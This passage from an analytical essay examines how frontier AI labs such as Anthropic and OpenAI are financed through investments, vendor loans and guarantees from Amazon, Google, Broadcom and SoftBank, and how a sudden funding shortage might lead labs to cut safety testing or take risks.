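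A stock market listing also makes it less likely that a company will fail to raise any money, because a listed company can usually sell shares at some price, even a bad one. A private company whose round fails may get nothing. At a value of $1.6 trillion, Anthropic could raise $50 billion by selling about 3% of the company. At $400 billion, it would have to sell about 11%, which would be painful for its owners but survivable.

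### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Much of the money that labs raise goes back to the companies that supplied it. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes how Amazon agreed in April 2026 to buy up to $25 billion of Anthropic's shares, while Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Such deals aren't a trick, though critics call them circular, because the computers are real and Anthropic's customers pay to use them. But the same event can stop both the investment and the cloud spending.

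For example, Rijo found in the contracts that Google can tie $30 billion of its promised investment in Anthropic to Anthropic's revenue. If sales disappoint, Anthropic may lose the investment as well. Such conditions protect Google, but they make the money least reliable when the lab needs it most. The earlier calculation used a fixed 80% chance of closing the next round, but under these conditions the chance falls when the lab does badly.

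Broadcom helps make Google's AI chips and lends Anthropic the money to rent them, through notes worth up to $42 billion. The interest rate is 9%, and all the interest is added to the debt, so a dollar of rent Anthropic pays this way becomes a debt of about $1.54 after five years.

Broadcom also guarantees other companies' loans. In one arrangement described in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a company created for the deal borrows $34.5 billion from investment funds and banks, buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and it then covers any shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Most of that $30 billion earns 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and is repaid after the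 rest, so it earns 8.5%.

Google plays a similar role for data centres. It backs the rent at five sites that the developer Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic, and builders have borrowed about $15.2 billion on that basis.

Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing. Lenders put up nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when its sales were running below $9 billion a year, and some lent without a guarantee. This is fair evidence that funding was available in 2026. But Broadcom guaranteed all but 13% of the chip loans, so most lenders were relying on Broadcom and Google. Anthropic would probably stop paying only in a slump that also reduced the value of used AI chips and Broadcom's own sales, so Broadcom would have to cover the loans when its own business was weak.

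Outsiders have trouble measuring these links. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* had to piece together the chip loans and Broadcom's guarantee from the filings of four other companies.

Suppliers can also end up investing less than they announced. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. The companies never completed that deal, and Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of shares in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round.

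### OpenAI and SoftBank

OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic because it still depends on private rounds. Its yearly sales were running above $25 billion by February 2026, when it reportedly told investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. In October, Primack reported that OpenAI was said to be raising another $30 billion. The November reports described a round of up to $20 billion, with $11 billion paid at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The difference may only reflect early rumors, and a company that can raise that much at that valuation has plenty of willing investors. But OpenAI has to persuade them again every few months, and $35 billion of Amazon's money still depends on conditions.

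Its plan to list in 2027 would reduce that dependence if the IPO market stays open, but that market can close quickly. American companies raised about $142 billion in IPOs in 2021 and less than $8 billion in 2022, after interest rates rose and technology shares fell.

SoftBank, OpenAI's largest financial backer, has stretched its finances to buy OpenAI shares. It sold its entire holding in Nvidia for $5.8 billion in October 2025, and in March 2026 it took out a $40 billion loan, due within about a year, mostly to invest in OpenAI. This exposes it to rollover risk, the chance that nobody will lend it the money to repay the old loan. SoftBank has also borrowed against its other major asset, a stake in the chip designer Arm, whose shares would probably fall in an AI slump.

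FTX's case suggests that if SoftBank got into trouble, OpenAI would keep the money SoftBank has already paid. But SoftBank might have to sell its OpenAI shares cheaply, which would lower the price other investors were willing to pay, and it couldn't lead the next round. SoftBank supplied about a third of the money OpenAI had raised by June, so the gap would be large.

Concentration makes all these problems worse. OpenAI and Anthropic took 43% of the world's venture funding in the first half of 2026, and Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft have invested in both. A bad year at one lab would make the same few investors doubt the other.

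### Official warnings

In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that if disappointment over AI led to a moderate fall in AI share prices and tighter credit, world economic growth in 2026 would be about 0.4 percentage points below its forecast of 3.3%. It also estimated that growth could be up to 0.3 points above the forecast if companies adopted AI quickly.

The Bank of England has worried more about debt. In December 2025 it cited estimates that the world might spend more than $5 trillion on AI infrastructure over five years, with about half coming from sources other than the big technology companies' own cash flow, mostly loans. A fall in share prices would then hurt lenders as well as shareholders. In April 2026, after the war with Iran had pushed up energy prices, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that several weaknesses in the financial system, including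 high prices for risky assets, had become more likely to cause trouble at the same time.

These warnings are about the economy, and neither institution claimed to know when a fall would come. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in its February round and about four times as much in November, so anyone who sold on the January warning has so far missed a large gain. The warnings could still prove right, since a higher price has further to fall. But a fall of just over a third from its IPO value would only return Anthropic to about where it stood in May, when it raised $65 billion without difficulty. Cutting off the leading labs' funding would take a much deeper fall, or one that frightened lenders.

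### What a sudden shortage would do to risk

In Gan's model, two racing labs are less likely than three to cause a catastrophe, so a funding shortage could make AI safer by removing labs from the race. But early-stage money falls first, so the labs most at risk of dropping out would be small ones such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, once they had spent what they have. These labs don't set the pace, and some of them exist to try something different from the leaders. Google and Meta could keep racing on their profits, and Anthropic could last for years.

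A long funding shortage would hurt OpenAI more than any other leading lab. Even then, a larger company would probably buy OpenAI or hire its staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection's. That would leave one fewer competitor, but OpenAI's researchers and computers would still be used to develop frontier AI.

The long contracts also mean that a fall in sales might speed up research for the first year or two. The lab has to pay for its computers whether or not it uses them, so it can train models on the machines left idle by lost customers at almost no extra cost. Research would slow down later, when the lab failed to order the next generation of data centres.

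Meanwhile the lab would need to save money, and it couldn't do so by cutting computing. It could cut staff, testing and anything else that doesn't bring in sales this year, and safety work is an obvious candidate. Studies of other industries support this concern. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, 2016) found that injuries at American companies rose with debt and after sudden losses of cash, and fell after unexpected windfalls. Nancy Rose (1990) found that lower profits went with more accidents at 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986, especially the smaller ones. In March 2023, while cutting 10,000 jobs, Microsoft closed a small team that had worked on the ethics of its AI products, though it kept its main office for responsible AI.

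A struggling lab might fire safety researchers even though they cost little compared with data centres, because a company in trouble may cut where it is free to rather than where it would save the most. It might lose sales by doing so if its customers care about reliability. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security in the month it raised over $100 billion, and it could move them back just as easily.

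A lab close to bankruptcy has another reason to take risks. Once its shares are nearly worthless, its owners lose little if a gamble fails, like the managers of a fund worth no more than it cost. Victims of an accident could also recover even less than before. The owners might be tempted to release a powerful model early to win customers back. The founders who control Anthropic may care enough about its mission to refuse, but they may also tell themselves that the risk is justified because somebody less careful will buy the lab if it fails.

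The effect on safety would depend on how quickly funding dried up. If funding gradually became more expensive, labs could plan to order fewer computers, and the race would slow without them having to fire the people who test the models. If it stopped suddenly, labs would still owe their computing bills, which would put pressure on the rest of the budget, including safety testing. Labs could prepare by setting aside several years of funding for safety work while investors are still generous. American nuclear reactor owners already have to set money aside during a plant's working life to pay for dismantling it, so that the money is there even if the owner fails.
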